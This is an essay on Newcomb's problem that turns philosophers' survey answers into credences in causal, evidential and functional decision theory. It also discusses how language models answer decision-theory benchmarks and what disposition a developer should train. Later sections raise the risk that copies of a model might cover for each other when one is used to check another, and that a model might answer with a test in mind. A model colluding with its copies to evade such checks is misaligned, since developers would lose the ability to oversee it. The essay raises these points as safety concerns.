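One-boxers need not accept EDT, though it is the obvious theory for them. Supporters of FDT also take one box, as do some causal theorists. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 2012 that a causal decision theorist should one-box once she includes her own decision-making in her causal model as a cause of both the prediction and the act. Other people one-box mainly because one-boxers end up rich, which does not commit them to EDT. Greene (2018) argues in *Success-First Decision Theories* that the expected riches of evidential theorists in Newcomb problems do not vindicate EDT, because their success does not generalise.

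Two-boxers are a mixed group as well. Ellery Eells defended EDT in the 1980s and used the tickle defence to argue that it recommends taking both boxes. A philosopher who agrees with Eells gives the same survey answer as the causal theorists but accepts EDT. Others may take both boxes but doubt CDT because of cases like Spencer's envelope, and have no general theory to replace it.

A vote can also reflect several theories at once. With a million dollars at stake, someone could have a credence of 0.9 in CDT and still answer "one box" as a hedge. If we count her as a supporter of EDT and then use the survey result in our own hedging, we count the million twice, once in her vote and once in our own calculation. The survey question did not mention money, but most philosophers who know the problem also know the usual amounts.

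It is easy to infer, without noticing, which theory people accept from how many boxes they take. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021) write in *The Evidentialist's Wager* that CDT has more adherents than EDT, and they cite the 2009 survey, which counted two-boxers rather than adherents of CDT. The colleagues include Shulman, who wrote about the specialists' lean, and Oesterheld and Treutlein, who collected the polls. The inference matters little to their argument, since they need only the claim that EDT deserves some credence, but it matters more to anyone estimating how much.

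### Turning the answers into a number

To get a credence from the survey answers, we have to decide whose answers to use, what to do with people who took no side, how much confidence to assign to "accept" and "lean", and how to average. The 2009 survey is better to practise on because it has separate counts of "accept" and "lean" for both the faculty and the specialists.

PhilPapers already has a scale for scoring answers. A respondent counts for 100 towards an answer if she accepts it, 75 if she leans toward it, 25 if she leans toward another option and 0 if she rejects it. A neutral answer counts for 50, whether the respondent is undecided, finds the question too unclear or thinks there is no fact of the matter. The scale leaves out people who skipped the question or did not know the problem.

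On this scale, the 13 specialists who accepted two boxes contribute 13, and the six who leaned that way contribute 4.5. The one who leaned toward one box contributes 0.25, and the seven who accepted one box contribute nothing. The total is 17.75, and dividing by 27 people gives 0.66. Simply counting votes gives 19/27, or 0.70. The scale lowers the figure because 7 of the 8 one-boxers accepted their answer outright, compared with only 13 of the 19 two-boxers.

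PhilPapers uses the scale to compare the two surveys. It would be odd to read it as probabilities, because few philosophers who "accept" two-boxing would be certain of it. A more cautious reading might put "accept" at 0.9 and "lean" at 0.7, though these numbers are guesses. The table shows the average credence in two-boxing under each rule. The rows that include undecided people assign 0.5 to them and to the 19 faculty members who found the question too unclear.

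| 2009 survey | Faculty | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Counting votes, undecided left out | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Counting votes, undecided included | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| PhilPapers scale, undecided left out | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| PhilPapers scale, undecided included | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Accept 0.9 and lean 0.7, undecided left out | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Accept 0.9 and lean 0.7, undecided included | 0.56 | 0.62 |

The faculty figure hardly changes. It would fall only to 0.55 even if everyone who skipped the question or did not know the problem were counted as 0.5. The specialists' figure changes by eight points, but it is higher than the faculty's under all six rules.

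It would be better to ask people how confident they are. Shulman did this with LessWrong members, and *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* reports that 77% of them were at least 80% confident in one-boxing. More than half of all respondents were at least 99% confident, so a person who answers "accept" could have a credence well above 0.9. Neither PhilPapers survey asked philosophers for a numerical confidence level.

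The figures in the table also depend on taking the ordinary average of people's credences. The main alternative is to take the geometric mean of the odds. We turn each credence into odds (0.9 becomes 9 to 1), multiply the odds together and take the *n*th root for *n* people. With "accept" at 0.9 and "lean" at 0.7, this gives average credences of 0.60 for the faculty and 0.66 for the specialists, both slightly higher than the ordinary averages.

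But geometric averaging is much more sensitive to what "accept" means. If it means 0.99, the specialists' geometric figure rises to 0.76, while their ordinary average rises only to 0.65. If it means 1, as on the PhilPapers scale, the odds are infinite and geometric averaging fails. Someone who isn't sure how to interpret "accept" therefore has a practical reason to use the ordinary average.

Both methods describe what the group believes, which may not be what an outsider should believe after learning the group's views. If two forecasters with different evidence each put the chance of rain at 0.7, it may be reasonable to be more than 70% confident of rain, but any average of their estimates is 0.7. The earlier calculation, which treated the specialists' votes as evidence, allows for this. With a correlation of 0.3, it gave odds of about 2 to 1 for two-boxing, or a probability of about 0.67.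 This is close to some of the averages here, but it depends on different guesses.

The choice of population has the largest effect on the resulting credences. Among people who took a side in 2020, the share choosing two boxes was 0.56 for all respondents and 0.77 for specialists. Using Veritasium's audience instead would give 0.33. How we treat the undecided or interpret "lean" matters far less, so debate about these credences should focus mostly on whose judgement to trust.

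### Dividing the result among theories

The last step is to turn a credence in two-boxing into credences in theories, and here the surveys offer almost no guidance. These are three ways to divide the specialists' 0.77 and 0.23, with made-up proportions in the second and third rows:

| Assumption | Causal theories | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| All two-boxers hold CDT and all one-boxers hold EDT | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0 |
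| A tenth of two-boxers agree with Eells, and one-boxers divide equally between EDT and FDT | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| All two-boxers hold CDT, a third of one-boxers agree with Spohn, and the rest hold FDT | 0.85 | 0 | 0.15 |

The same votes are compatible with a credence in EDT of 0.23 or of zero. A careful person would also reserve some credence for theories that nobody has proposed yet.

How we divide our credence between EDT and FDT hardly matters for Newcomb's problem itself. Both theories give the same sums there, so we need only the total credence in theories that favour one box. The division matters more in variants of the problem. When both boxes are transparent, for instance, only FDT favours leaving the thousand, and we can't determine from the specialists' votes on the ordinary problem whether to give that advice a weight of 0.15 or none.

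Arguments have to settle how much of the one-boxers' share should go to FDT. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* argues that FDT sometimes makes bizarre recommendations. It appeals to a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that someone who knows for certain what state the world is in and what each act would pay should choose the act that pays most. Leaving a visible $1,000 on the table violates this principle. Anyone who finds the principle obvious will give FDT a small part of the one-boxers' share, whatever the survey result.

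### Hedging between theories

The obvious way to act on credences in decision theories is to follow the theory with the highest credence, a rule known as My Favourite Theory. Under this rule, someone with a credence of 0.56 in CDT should take both boxes whatever the prize, and so should someone with a credence of 0.77.

The philosopher William MacAskill suggested a different rule. MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, explored the view that a decision should take uncertainty about decision theory itself into account. His version treats the theories much as the theories treat the facts. To find an act's expected choiceworthiness, you multiply the value that each theory gives the act by your credence in that theory, then add up the results. You choose the act with the highest total. With only two theories, the sum is

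expected choiceworthiness of an act = (credence in CDT × its value under CDT) + (credence in EDT × its value under EDT).

He motivates the rule partly by expert disagreement. Intelligent and well-informed philosophers disagree so deeply about CDT and EDT that he thinks nobody should be certain of either. MacAskill and colleagues argue similarly in the later paper that, because some able decision theorists endorse EDT, one should not be "anywhere near certain" of CDT, even if it is the more likely of the two. Neither paper derives a credence from the number of experts on each side. Their arguments don't require this, because a small credence in EDT can outweigh a large credence in CDT when much more is at stake under EDT.

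A pair of cases supports the idea that people already think this way. In the first, the transparent box contains a stick of gum, and the opaque box contains a million doses of a cure for a fatal disease if the predictor foresaw you taking only that box. CDT favors taking both boxes, but only for a stick of gum, while EDT favors taking just the opaque box, for a million lives. Most of us would surely leave the gum. In the second case, the transparent box contains a million doses, and the opaque box contains another million and a stick of gum if the predictor foresaw one-boxing. Now EDT favors one-boxing by only a stick of gum, while CDT favors two-boxing by a million lives, and it seems right to take both boxes.

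EDT favours one box in both cases and CDT favours two in both, so neither theory fits both reactions. Hedging between them does, because someone who hedged and faced both cases at once would take one box in the first and two in the second.

These reactions might instead come from doubts about the set-up. Ninan's point about ordinary one-boxers applies here too. If you think there is even a slight chance that your choice affects the opaque box, CDT recommends leaving the gum. MacAskill replied that his own reactions would stay the same if ten thousand lives replaced the gum. The doubt would then have to be at least 1 in 100 to explain leaving the transparent box, and it is harder to believe that people who accept the story doubt it that much. MacAskill was reporting only his own intuitions, but he and his colleagues say they also ran a study in which people were more likely to one-box when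 the stakes were higher for EDT than for CDT.

They also offer an argument that does not depend on huge numbers of lives. Suppose the transparent box contains $980,000, the opaque box may contain $1,000,000, and the predictor is 99% accurate. Both acts are then worth $990,000 under EDT, while two-boxing is better by $980,000 under CDT. Someone with a credence of 0.9 in EDT and 0.1 in CDT loses nothing by taking both boxes, even by EDT's standards. If the transparent box is empty, CDT is indifferent and EDT strongly favours taking one box, so even a convinced causal theorist loses nothing by taking just one. It is hard to explain why the first person ought to take both boxes and the second only one without a sense of "ought" that depends on all the theories you find credible.

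Their other example is a book sent back from the year 10,000 that reveals the correct decision theory and costs $5. Refusing to buy the book before a choice that might save ten lives seems reckless. But buying it and then two-boxing is worse than just two-boxing according to CDT, and buying it and then one-boxing is worse than just one-boxing according to EDT. The book is worth buying only if uncertainty between the theories can affect what you should do.

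MacAskill and colleagues say it remains an open question whether hedging is right. One difficulty is a regress. The hedging rule is itself a kind of decision theory, so a person can be uncertain about it too, and would seem to need a further rule to handle that uncertainty. They don't think anyone should give zero credence to My Favourite Theory, a rival rule. Another difficulty is that CDT and EDT are already meant to be accounts of what is rational, so it is unclear what kind of "ought" is left for the hedging rule.

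### What hedging implies for belief

A person can accept the conclusions of both papers, although they seem to support opposite sides. MacAskill concluded in 2016 that decision-theoretic uncertainty gives us strong new arguments for preferring the causal approach, which is mainly a claim about which theory to believe. The later paper concludes that altruists should usually act as EDT recommends, which is a claim about what to do.

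If people hedge, the one-boxing intuition in the standard problem is poor evidence for EDT, because even a small credence in EDT is enough to produce it. MacAskill proposed testing intuitions on a balanced case instead, in which the transparent box contains $10 and the opaque box may contain $20. With a perfect predictor, EDT favours one box by $10 and CDT favours two by $10. MacAskill had once considered himself a keen one-boxer, but he felt almost no inclination to take one box in this case. He began to feel it only when the possible prize was about twenty times the sure amount. For someone who hedges by weighting the dollars at stake under each theory by their credence in it, switching at that point corresponds to a credence of about 0.05 in EDT.

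A better survey question than "one box or two?" might be how large the prize would have to be before the respondent took only one box. Her answer would give a credence directly, without anyone having to interpret "accept" or "lean". The method would still work only for respondents who hedge, and someone who always two-boxes would give no switching point.

MacAskill also described a case in which a person's own choice counts as evidence about the theories. Sophie has a credence of 0.51 in EDT and 0.49 in CDT. She is nearly sure that the opaque box contains the power to save two million lives and the transparent box the power to save one million, though if she two-boxes she expects the opaque box to be empty. In millions of lives, one-boxing is worth 2 under both theories, and two-boxing is worth 1 under EDT and 3 under CDT. With her present credences, two-boxing has an expected value of 0.51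 × 1 + 0.49 × 3 = 1.98, which is less than 2, so she should take one box.

But Sophie thinks that what typical people do in such cases is good evidence about which theory is correct, and she considers herself typical. If she two-boxed, her credence in CDT would rise to 0.6. An evidential version of the hedging rule uses that later credence, which makes two-boxing worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.2. Under this version she should take both boxes, even though she can foresee that doing so will save fewer lives. MacAskill used this to weaken the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument, since here the evidential approach predictably does worse. The case depends on treating one person's choice as substantial evidence about rationality, and the correlations among decision theorists' votes are a good reason to doubt that one choice is such strong evidence.

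### Where the threshold lies

To see what the survey credences imply, treat all the credence in two-boxing as credence in CDT and the rest as credence in EDT, and let a dollar count equally under both. On the earlier sums for a 99% predictor, two-boxing then has the higher expected choiceworthiness in the standard problem only if

credence in CDT × $1,000 > (1 − credence in CDT) × $979,000,

which requires a credence in CDT above 979/980, or about 0.999. Neither 0.56 nor 0.77 comes close. Someone who adopted either group's credences and hedged in dollars would take one box, even though most members of both groups who took a side voted for two.

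The votes matter more when the prize is smaller. If the transparent box contains $1,000, the opaque box may contain a prize of *M* dollars and the predictor's accuracy is *a*, the threshold simplifies to

1 − 1,000 / ((2*a* − 1) × *M*).

With a 99% predictor, this gives:

| Possible prize in the opaque box | One-boxing's advantage under EDT | Two-boxing needs a credence in CDT above |
|---|---|---|
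| $2,000 | $960 | 0.49 |
| $3,000 | $1,940 | 0.66 |
| $5,000 | $3,900 | 0.80 |
| $10,000 | $8,800 | 0.90 |
| $1,000,000 | $979,000 | 0.999 |

The two groups' credences lead to different choices at $3,000. One-boxing comes out ahead by 0.44 × $1,940 − 0.56 × $1,000, or about $294, with the general philosophers' credence of 0.56, while two-boxing comes out ahead by about $324 with the specialists' 0.77.

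Taking one box becomes the better choice once the prize exceeds about $2,300 on the general philosophers' credence, or about $4,400 on the specialists'. The choice between trusting philosophers in general and trusting specialists therefore affects the decision only when the prize falls within that fairly narrow range.

When the credence is close to the threshold, the details of the conversion can change the recommendation. With a $3,000 prize, the threshold is 0.660. Counting the 2009 specialists' votes gives a credence of 0.70, so the recommendation is to take two boxes. The PhilPapers scale, which scores "lean" as 0.75 instead of 1, gives 0.657, so the recommendation is to take one. A recommendation that depends on how "lean" is scored doesn't deserve much trust.

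The dollar amounts may mislead in the standard problem too, because for most people the second half-million dollars is worth less than the first. MacAskill said he would be roughly indifferent between $1,000 for certain and a 1% chance of a million. If the predictor is perfect, someone with those preferences has about 99 times as much at stake under EDT as under CDT, instead of 979 times. The threshold falls from 0.999 to 0.99, which is still far above the specialists' 0.77.

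### Whether a dollar counts equally under both theories

All these thresholds depend on comparing an amount under EDT with the same amount under CDT. Such comparisons between theories are notoriously difficult in ethics. Someone unsure whether to push a man off a bridge to save five others may find no common unit for comparing the deaths that matter under one theory with the rights violation that another forbids.

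MacAskill and colleagues think that decision theories are easier to compare. CDT and EDT are both rules for maximising expected value, and they differ only over which probabilities to use. Neither specifies what to value, so you bring the same values to both calculations, and a dollar or a life saved should count the same in each. The two theories also agree on every choice where your act is evidence only of what it causes, and those choices are a natural place to match their scales.

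A critic could object that this unfairly favours EDT. MacAskill and colleagues consider the objection by comparing the case with one in population ethics. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, and average utilitarianism by the average. If we match the two in a world with one person, then in a world with *n* people an extra unit of welfare for everyone is worth *n* times as much under the total view, so hedging will nearly always favour the total view. Some philosophers take this as a reason to reject the matching.

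They reply that their own scale doesn't always favour one side. Suppose the transparent box contains $10,000 for a good charity, and the opaque box may contain $20,000 for it. Your evil twin faces the same choice with half the amounts, always chooses as you do, and gives his winnings to a cause that undoes the charity's work dollar for dollar. Two-boxing is better by $10,000 under CDT, but one-boxing is better by only $4,800 under EDT, because your choice is also evidence of how much your twin will win. So correlations between people can lower the stakes for EDT as well as raise them.

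That answers the claim that EDT must always win, but it doesn't show that the scale is the right one. We could instead give each theory equal stakes in every choice, by treating the gap between its better and worse act as one unit. The threshold would then be 0.5 whatever the prize, and a credence in CDT of either 0.56 or 0.77 would favour taking two boxes. But in the case of the cure and the gum, a stick of gum under CDT would count for as much as a million lives under EDT, which I find hard to accept. Someone who distrusts comparisons between theories might still prefer this method to a scale on which a credence of 0.77 in CDT has almost no effect on what she does with a million-dollar box.

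### When other people face the same choice

*The Evidentialist's Wager* argues that the stakes under EDT are even higher for an altruist, who cares about what happens to others as well as to herself. If people similar to her face similar choices, her choice is evidence about theirs. Their gains therefore count under EDT, but not under CDT, because she doesn't cause what they do. MacAskill and colleagues think the universe probably contains a great many such people, in which case an altruist should usually follow EDT even if she has a much higher credence in CDT.

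One other person who chooses as you do can be enough to outweigh the specialists' lean. In the example with the $3,000 prize, if the winnings go to charity and that person is certain to do so, one-boxing is better by $3,880 under EDT, while two-boxing is still better by $1,000 under CDT. The credence in CDT above which two-boxing is favoured rises from 0.66 to about 0.80, so a credence of 0.77 now favours one-boxing. With ten people in total, the threshold is about 0.95.

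One reply is to give EDT no credence at all. One participant in a forum discussion, *If we can find a problem where EDT clearly and irrevocably gives the wrong answer*, does this, citing a problem called XOR Blackmail. In the usual version, a reliable predictor knows whether your house has a ruinous termite infestation. It sends you a letter asking for $1,000 only if exactly one of two things is true: your house has termites, or you will pay. Once you have the letter, paying is good evidence that the house has no termites, so EDT recommends it, even though paying doesn't affect whether there are termites. Another participant thought this test too strict, since every theory might fail it unless we limit it to fair problems.

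Even if EDT deserves no credence, the argument may survive. FDT recommends refusing to pay the blackmailer but still recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. MacAskill and colleagues note that their argument also applies to someone who is unsure between CDT and FDT, because FDT too can take account of non-causal correlations. Moving the one-boxers' 0.23 from EDT to FDT would leave the thresholds for Newcomb's problem unchanged. A two-boxer who accepts hedging and the common scale could avoid the conclusion only by being almost certain that every theory favouring one box is wrong, and a vote of 35 to 10 among specialists cannot justify that much confidence.

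## Whether an AI developer should adopt the specialists' credences, 2017 to 2026

The credences worked out so far were for one person who makes one choice and can reconsider later. An AI developer trains a model once and then runs a huge number of copies, which all share the same tendencies in Newcomb-like situations. Someone at the company who had read the 2020 survey might propose giving the model the specialists' credences, about 0.77 in causal theories and 0.23 in theories that favour one box. This would mean training against the model's existing tendency, because current language models lean heavily towards one box.

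### What language models answer

In 2024 Oesterheld and several colleagues published a set of multiple-choice questions, now called DTBench, to test how language models reason about problems like Newcomb's. It contains 537 questions, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The 407 capability questions, such as what CDT recommends in a given case, have correct answers, and random guessing gets 40% of them right. The other 130 concern attitudes, such as whether the model recommends one-boxing, and have no agreed answers.

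*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), a paper on cooperation between models, includes sample questions of this kind. One attitude question describes a prisoner's dilemma between two exact copies, in which the second does not see what the first chose. A capability question is whether Alice, who is about to face Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, should buy a sleep mask. If Alice follows EDT, she should want one. If she can see a million dollars, she will take both boxes, so a predictor who knows this will not put the million in. With the mask on, she will take one box and probably get the million.

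*Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, a forum post from early 2026, summarizes the 2024 paper as finding that models were more likely to one-box if they scored higher on the capability questions or on general tests of ability. The models in that study are long out of date, but the same correlation appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one language model. Anthropic also found that letting a model reason for longer before answering raised both its capability score and its rate of agreement with EDT.

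Misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the lean in the best models. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fable 5 gets 98% of the capability questions right, so it can nearly always identify what each theory recommends.

It is less clear which one-boxing theory the models' answers fit. DTBench measures only agreement with EDT and CDT, and on most of its questions EDT and FDT give the same answer. An earlier Anthropic evaluation, of Claude Opus 4.7, drew criticism for the same limitation. According to the blog post *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Yudkowsky responded that one could still look for the pattern FDT predicts. A model that follows FDT should agree with EDT on Newcomb's problem and with CDT on medical cases like Nozick's paternity example.

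In the card for Mythos 5, Anthropic looked at the model's written reasoning. At the highest effort setting, Mythos 5 mentioned FDT in most of its answers to the attitude questions, and in 102 of them it worked out what FDT or a close relative would recommend. In 90 of those it concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it always chose the answer they shared. In the other 12 it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT rather than EDT, and it chose FDT's answer in 10. So the model seems closer to FDT than to EDT, but the evidence is only the 12 transcripts where it concluded that the two differed, and no expert had labelled what FDT recommends on these questions. Anthropic also says the model may have answered partly with a test in mind.

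Informal tests give a similar picture. In *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, from June 2025, the leading models were asked whether they would one-box or two-box, with web search turned off, and all of them chose one box. So did all seven newer models in the early 2026 post, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3. But these prompts were about what the model would do, or about its "personal" answer. The prompt in *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey* was about how a model would answer "if you had opinions". None of these prompts asks directly which choice is rational. Models can also change their answers when a prompt is repeated, as a commenter on the LessWrong version of *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* had noticed with a different philosophical question.

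One variation in the early 2026 test cut the possible prize from $1,000,000 to $1,001. Only two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, switched to taking both boxes. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* treats sticking to one box as a sign of principle, which seems wrong. With a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxing averages about $991 and two-boxing about $1,010, so EDT and FDT both recommend taking both boxes. One-boxing has the higher average only if the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time. Claude answered as if the predictor never failed, which is a fair reading of the story. Grok 4 calculated the same two averages as DeepSeek but took one box anyway, which neither EDT nor FDT supports.

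The models were also asked about a case like Nozick's in which a gene causes both smoking and cancer. Qwen3-Max declined to answer, and all the others said they would smoke, as CDT and FDT recommend. Smoking here and one-boxing in Newcomb's problem together fit FDT, but they also fit EDT with the tickle defence.

Treating the models as a new panel of experts would overcount their opinions, because their answers are far from independent. This is so even though they can set out the arguments and the more capable ones lean further towards one box. David Freeborn, a philosopher at Northeastern University's London campus, gave a variety of models the 2020 PhilPapers survey and found that they often agreed with each other where philosophers disagree. Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* reports that their answers also tended to match the views of "Bayesian rationalists"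 and effective altruists. Freeborn thinks training data may be part of the reason. Very few people who post on LessWrong endorse two-boxing, and models are trained on a great deal of online text. By the earlier formula for correlated votes, seven models whose answers correlate at 0.9 count as about 1.1 independent opinions.

### Anthropic's reasons for testing this

Anthropic runs the evaluation because a model's decision theory may affect how future models deal with copies of themselves. It thinks models that lean towards EDT might cooperate with each other more easily, even without any contact. It sees an advantage in this, because other agents might find such a model easier to cooperate with, but also a danger, because two copies of a model might cover for each other when a developer uses one to check the other's work. In explaining the test, Anthropic doesn't name a theory it wants its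 models to follow.

Anthropic also cites an argument by Alex Mallen that reinforcement learning might push models towards CDT. In reinforcement learning, a developer lets a model try a task many times and strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high reward. Suppose the task is a game between copies of the model, in which each copy can pay $1 to give its partner $3. If half the copies pay, each copy receives $1.50 on average, so those that pay gain $0.50 and those that don't gain $1.50. Training that strengthens behaviour with above-average rewards will therefore favour not paying, until no copy pays and each gets nothing instead of the $2 it would have gained if all had paid.

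A model might learn from such training to reason as CDT recommends, or it might just learn to keep its money in that game. The trend Anthropic has measured so far is away from CDT. Still, the argument suggests that a model could acquire a decision theory nobody chose. Three of the researchers behind the 2024 dataset lead a project at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* quotes their concern that companies might train systems towards CDT without realising it.

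Cooper, Oesterheld and their co-authors, who work at Redwood and Anthropic, have built an index of how well models reason about questions that nobody can settle by experiment or proof. It includes the DTBench capability questions but leaves out the 130 attitude questions, so a model gets no credit for preferring either answer to Newcomb's problem. That seems a sensible way to score a disputed question, but it leaves open what a developer should do about the preference its model already has.

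### Choosing an act and choosing a disposition

Most philosophers probably took the survey question to be about someone standing in front of the boxes, after the predictor has made its forecast. A developer usually chooses before the forecast, and it chooses a disposition rather than an act.

An AI developer has a chance at the million that Lewis's two-boxers never had, provided the predictor will examine the finished model before filling the box. The training then causes the prediction, so CDT gives the developer the same expected payoffs as EDT and favours a model that takes one box. A committed two-boxer can therefore advise the developer to build a one-boxer without changing her views. Like Gibbard and Harper, she would say that the predictor rewards irrationality, and she would add that a developer who wants the reward should build an irrational model. Joyce says much the same about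 a causal theorist who could change herself before the prediction.

The theories disagree again if the predictor made its forecast before the training, perhaps by studying an earlier model in the same series. The developer can no longer affect what is in the opaque box, so CDT recommends a model that takes both boxes. EDT and FDT still recommend a model that takes only the opaque box, provided the forecast is accurate about the new model too. The specialists' credence in CDT matters to a developer mainly in cases like this, and the surveys don't distinguish these cases from others.

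Predictors are also less fanciful when the chooser is software. Anyone with a copy of a model can run it on the same question and see what it does, although José Luis Bermúdez argues in Ahmed's collection that an ideal agent could never face a Newcomb problem, and many members of the public doubt that such a predictor could exist. Even without a copy, models' answers to test questions provide some information. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* measures how similar two models are by how often their answers to Newcomb-like questions match, which for random answers is about 34% of the time.

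Companies usually run models with some randomness, so a predictor would have to work with the probability of each choice. If it filled the box whenever one-boxing was the more likely choice, a model that one-boxed 51% of the time would get the million every time and the extra thousand 49% of the time, for an average of $1,000,490. Nozick closed this loophole by stipulating that the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who decides by coin toss, and a sensible predictor would do the same for models that randomise like this.

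Preston Greene's "success-first" approach comes closest to the developer's question. As Spencer describes it, decision theorists should look for theories and then find out how well each brings about what is ultimately valuable under certain idealised conditions. If we apply this to dispositions instead of single acts, the best theory recommends one-boxing even when both boxes are transparent. A two-boxer will object that a profitable disposition can still produce irrational acts. But a developer needs to know how its systems will fare, and it can accept Greene's method for that purpose without settling what rationality is.

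One of the DTBench questions shows that the method doesn't simply favour EDT. The question is a version of XOR Blackmail in which a scandal that would cost you $150 million replaces the termites, and the letter asks for $100 million. EDT again recommends paying, while CDT and FDT recommend refusing, as did Mythos 5. If the chance of a scandal is 10%, an agent disposed to pay loses $105 million on average, because it gets the letter and pays whenever there is no scandal. An agent disposed to refuse loses $15 million on average. A developer would want a model that refuses to pay here and takes one box in Newcomb's problem, a combination that neither EDT nor CDT recommends in its standard form.

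Earnings aren't the only consideration either. If a model's goals differ a little from its developer's, being able to cooperate with its copies without communicating makes it more dangerous. A developer that uses copies to check each other therefore has a reason to be wary of models that treat their copies' choices as linked to their own, even though this disposition makes money from predictors.

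### How far a developer should defer

A developer has a better reason than most people to listen to outsiders. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* notes that many people at the leading AI companies come from the rationalist community, and LessWrong members favoured one box by about 9 to 1. If the staff trust their own judgement, the opinion of one unusual group will go into every copy of the model, where a mistake could do more harm than a single philosopher's would. Most of the staff have presumably also spent far less time on Newcomb's problem than the 48 specialists have. On Elga's equal weight view, the company should treat the specialists' disagreement as a sign that it may be wrong.

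The specialists answered a different question from the one a developer faces. To defer to them properly, a developer would have to ask them what disposition to give a system whose choices other people will forecast, and whether the answer depends on when they make the forecast. Most specialists would presumably recommend one-boxing for the ordinary case, because so many two-boxers already grant that being a one-boxer is advantageous. Training a model to take both boxes because 35 out of 48 specialists would do so themselves would misapply their advice.

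Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger would have the developer follow the arguments and give the specialists' votes little or no weight. A company can afford to hire people to study the arguments for months, and anything the specialists know about Newcomb's problem is in print. FDT's defenders also argue that an AI that followed CDT and could rewrite itself would turn itself into a one-boxer for all future forecasts. A developer who installs CDT is therefore installing a theory that recommends its own replacement, and it seems simpler to start with one that doesn't.

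Two-boxers can repeat Gibbard and Harper's reply, which defends CDT as a theory but gives a developer little reason to install it. The more serious difficulty is that the developer has to judge the arguments itself. Cooper and colleagues have tried to measure how well models do this, using 1,461 arguments against 560 short texts on decision theory, philosophy and AI risk. Cooper rated nearly all the arguments herself. Where a second person also rated them, the two agreed fairly closely, at least compared with how closely models agreed with people. This is some evidence that people can agree on how good an argument is without first agreeing on the conclusion, although similar training could also explain the agreement. A developer that follows the arguments still depends on a few people's judgement, and it should want some of those people to be two-boxers.

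Another option is to give the model a wide spread of credences rather than commit it to one theory. The best reason to do this is that waiting might do little harm. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* points out that no physical experiment is needed to find the right answer to Newcomb's problem, so philosophical progress could be quick once there are very large numbers of capable AI systems. A developer that commits its models to one theory now might be deciding something that better reasoners could settle in a few years. It might also bias those reasoners, since a model trained to prefer one answer is a poor judge of the question.

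But training will give a model some disposition even while the question is unsettled. If nobody chooses that disposition, it will come from online text and whatever games the model happened to play. Spreading credence across the theories isn't fully neutral either. With the usual amounts of money, someone who hedges by comparing the dollars at stake under each theory takes one box on almost any credences, so a model that hedged this way would behave like a one-boxer whenever the prize was large. In what is probably the best version of this option, the developer would avoid rewarding either answer for its own sake, check after each round of training whether the model's attitudes had shifted, and keep the ability to change them.

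A developer could also consult decision theorists to make its choice more legitimate. On this view, it doesn't much matter whether they are likely to be right. A private company that settles a disputed question for many people who never agreed to its answer should be able to show them that it consulted widely and did not simply install its founders' opinions. Courts and medical regulators consult outsiders partly for this reason. A company would be easier to trust and correct if it published its choice, its reasons, and the best objections.

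Philosophers have no obvious authority to speak for everyone else, though. If legitimacy comes from the people affected, the public has a stronger claim, and most of the public favours taking one box. If legitimacy comes from an open process, the vote count hardly matters, and the company could consult everybody properly and still get the answer wrong. Legitimacy is therefore a good reason to publish a decision and invite criticism, but it does little to show what the decision should be.

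### Which experts to ask

All of these options except the second depend on who counts as an expert. Bourget and Chalmers invited philosophers, so their results don't cover the views of computer scientists, economists or game theorists, apart from any who also belonged to a philosophy department. Oesterheld has published on decision theory and wrote most of the DTBench questions, but someone with his current job at Redwood would not have been invited.

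The closest group in the survey is philosophers of computing and information. According to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, of the 18 who knew the problem, nine (50%) chose two boxes and four (22%) chose one. That is too few people to conclude much from, but the result doesn't suggest that thinking about computers leads philosophers to choose one box.

Specialists may also be familiar with the idea of copies. Bensinger mentions a theory that the dispute comes down to whether you identify with your body or with the algorithm you run. On a related survey question, 67% of 18 decision theorists took the psychological view of personal identity, on which, roughly, you go wherever your psychology goes, compared with 44% of philosophers in general. So either the theory is wrong or, as Bensinger also suggests, the specialists have not worked out what their view of identity implies for decisions.

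People who build agents sometimes reject both of the survey's main options. According to *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), a machine-learning paper that uses Newcomb's problem as an example, neither CDT nor EDT accurately captures the problem's causal structure. Some philosophers have similar doubts. In Ahmed's collection, Reuben Stern argues that the right choice depends on how we should represent the agent's agency in a causal diagram.

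Economists have worked on the developer's question for decades under other names. Spencer lists monetary policy among the places where realistic Newcomb problems might arise. A central bank wants people to expect low inflation so that they ask for smaller pay rises. Once wages are set, the bank could gain by letting inflation rise, but people who can predict this will expect high inflation from the start. The usual advice is to give the bank rules or a governor that will keep inflation low even when the bank could gain by raising it. An economist can give that advice while accepting the dominance argument for single acts. Game theory students likewise learn that defecting is the dominant choice in a single prisoner's dilemma, and that you can benefit from binding yourself in advance.

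People in these fields would bring useful experience, but they are subject to selection effects too. Someone who works on predictable agents at an AI safety organisation may have come to the subject through Yudkowsky, just as a philosopher may have come to it through Lewis. A developer would learn more by polling each field separately than by combining the votes, and by asking separate questions about dispositions and acts.

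### A buying agent and a wholesaler

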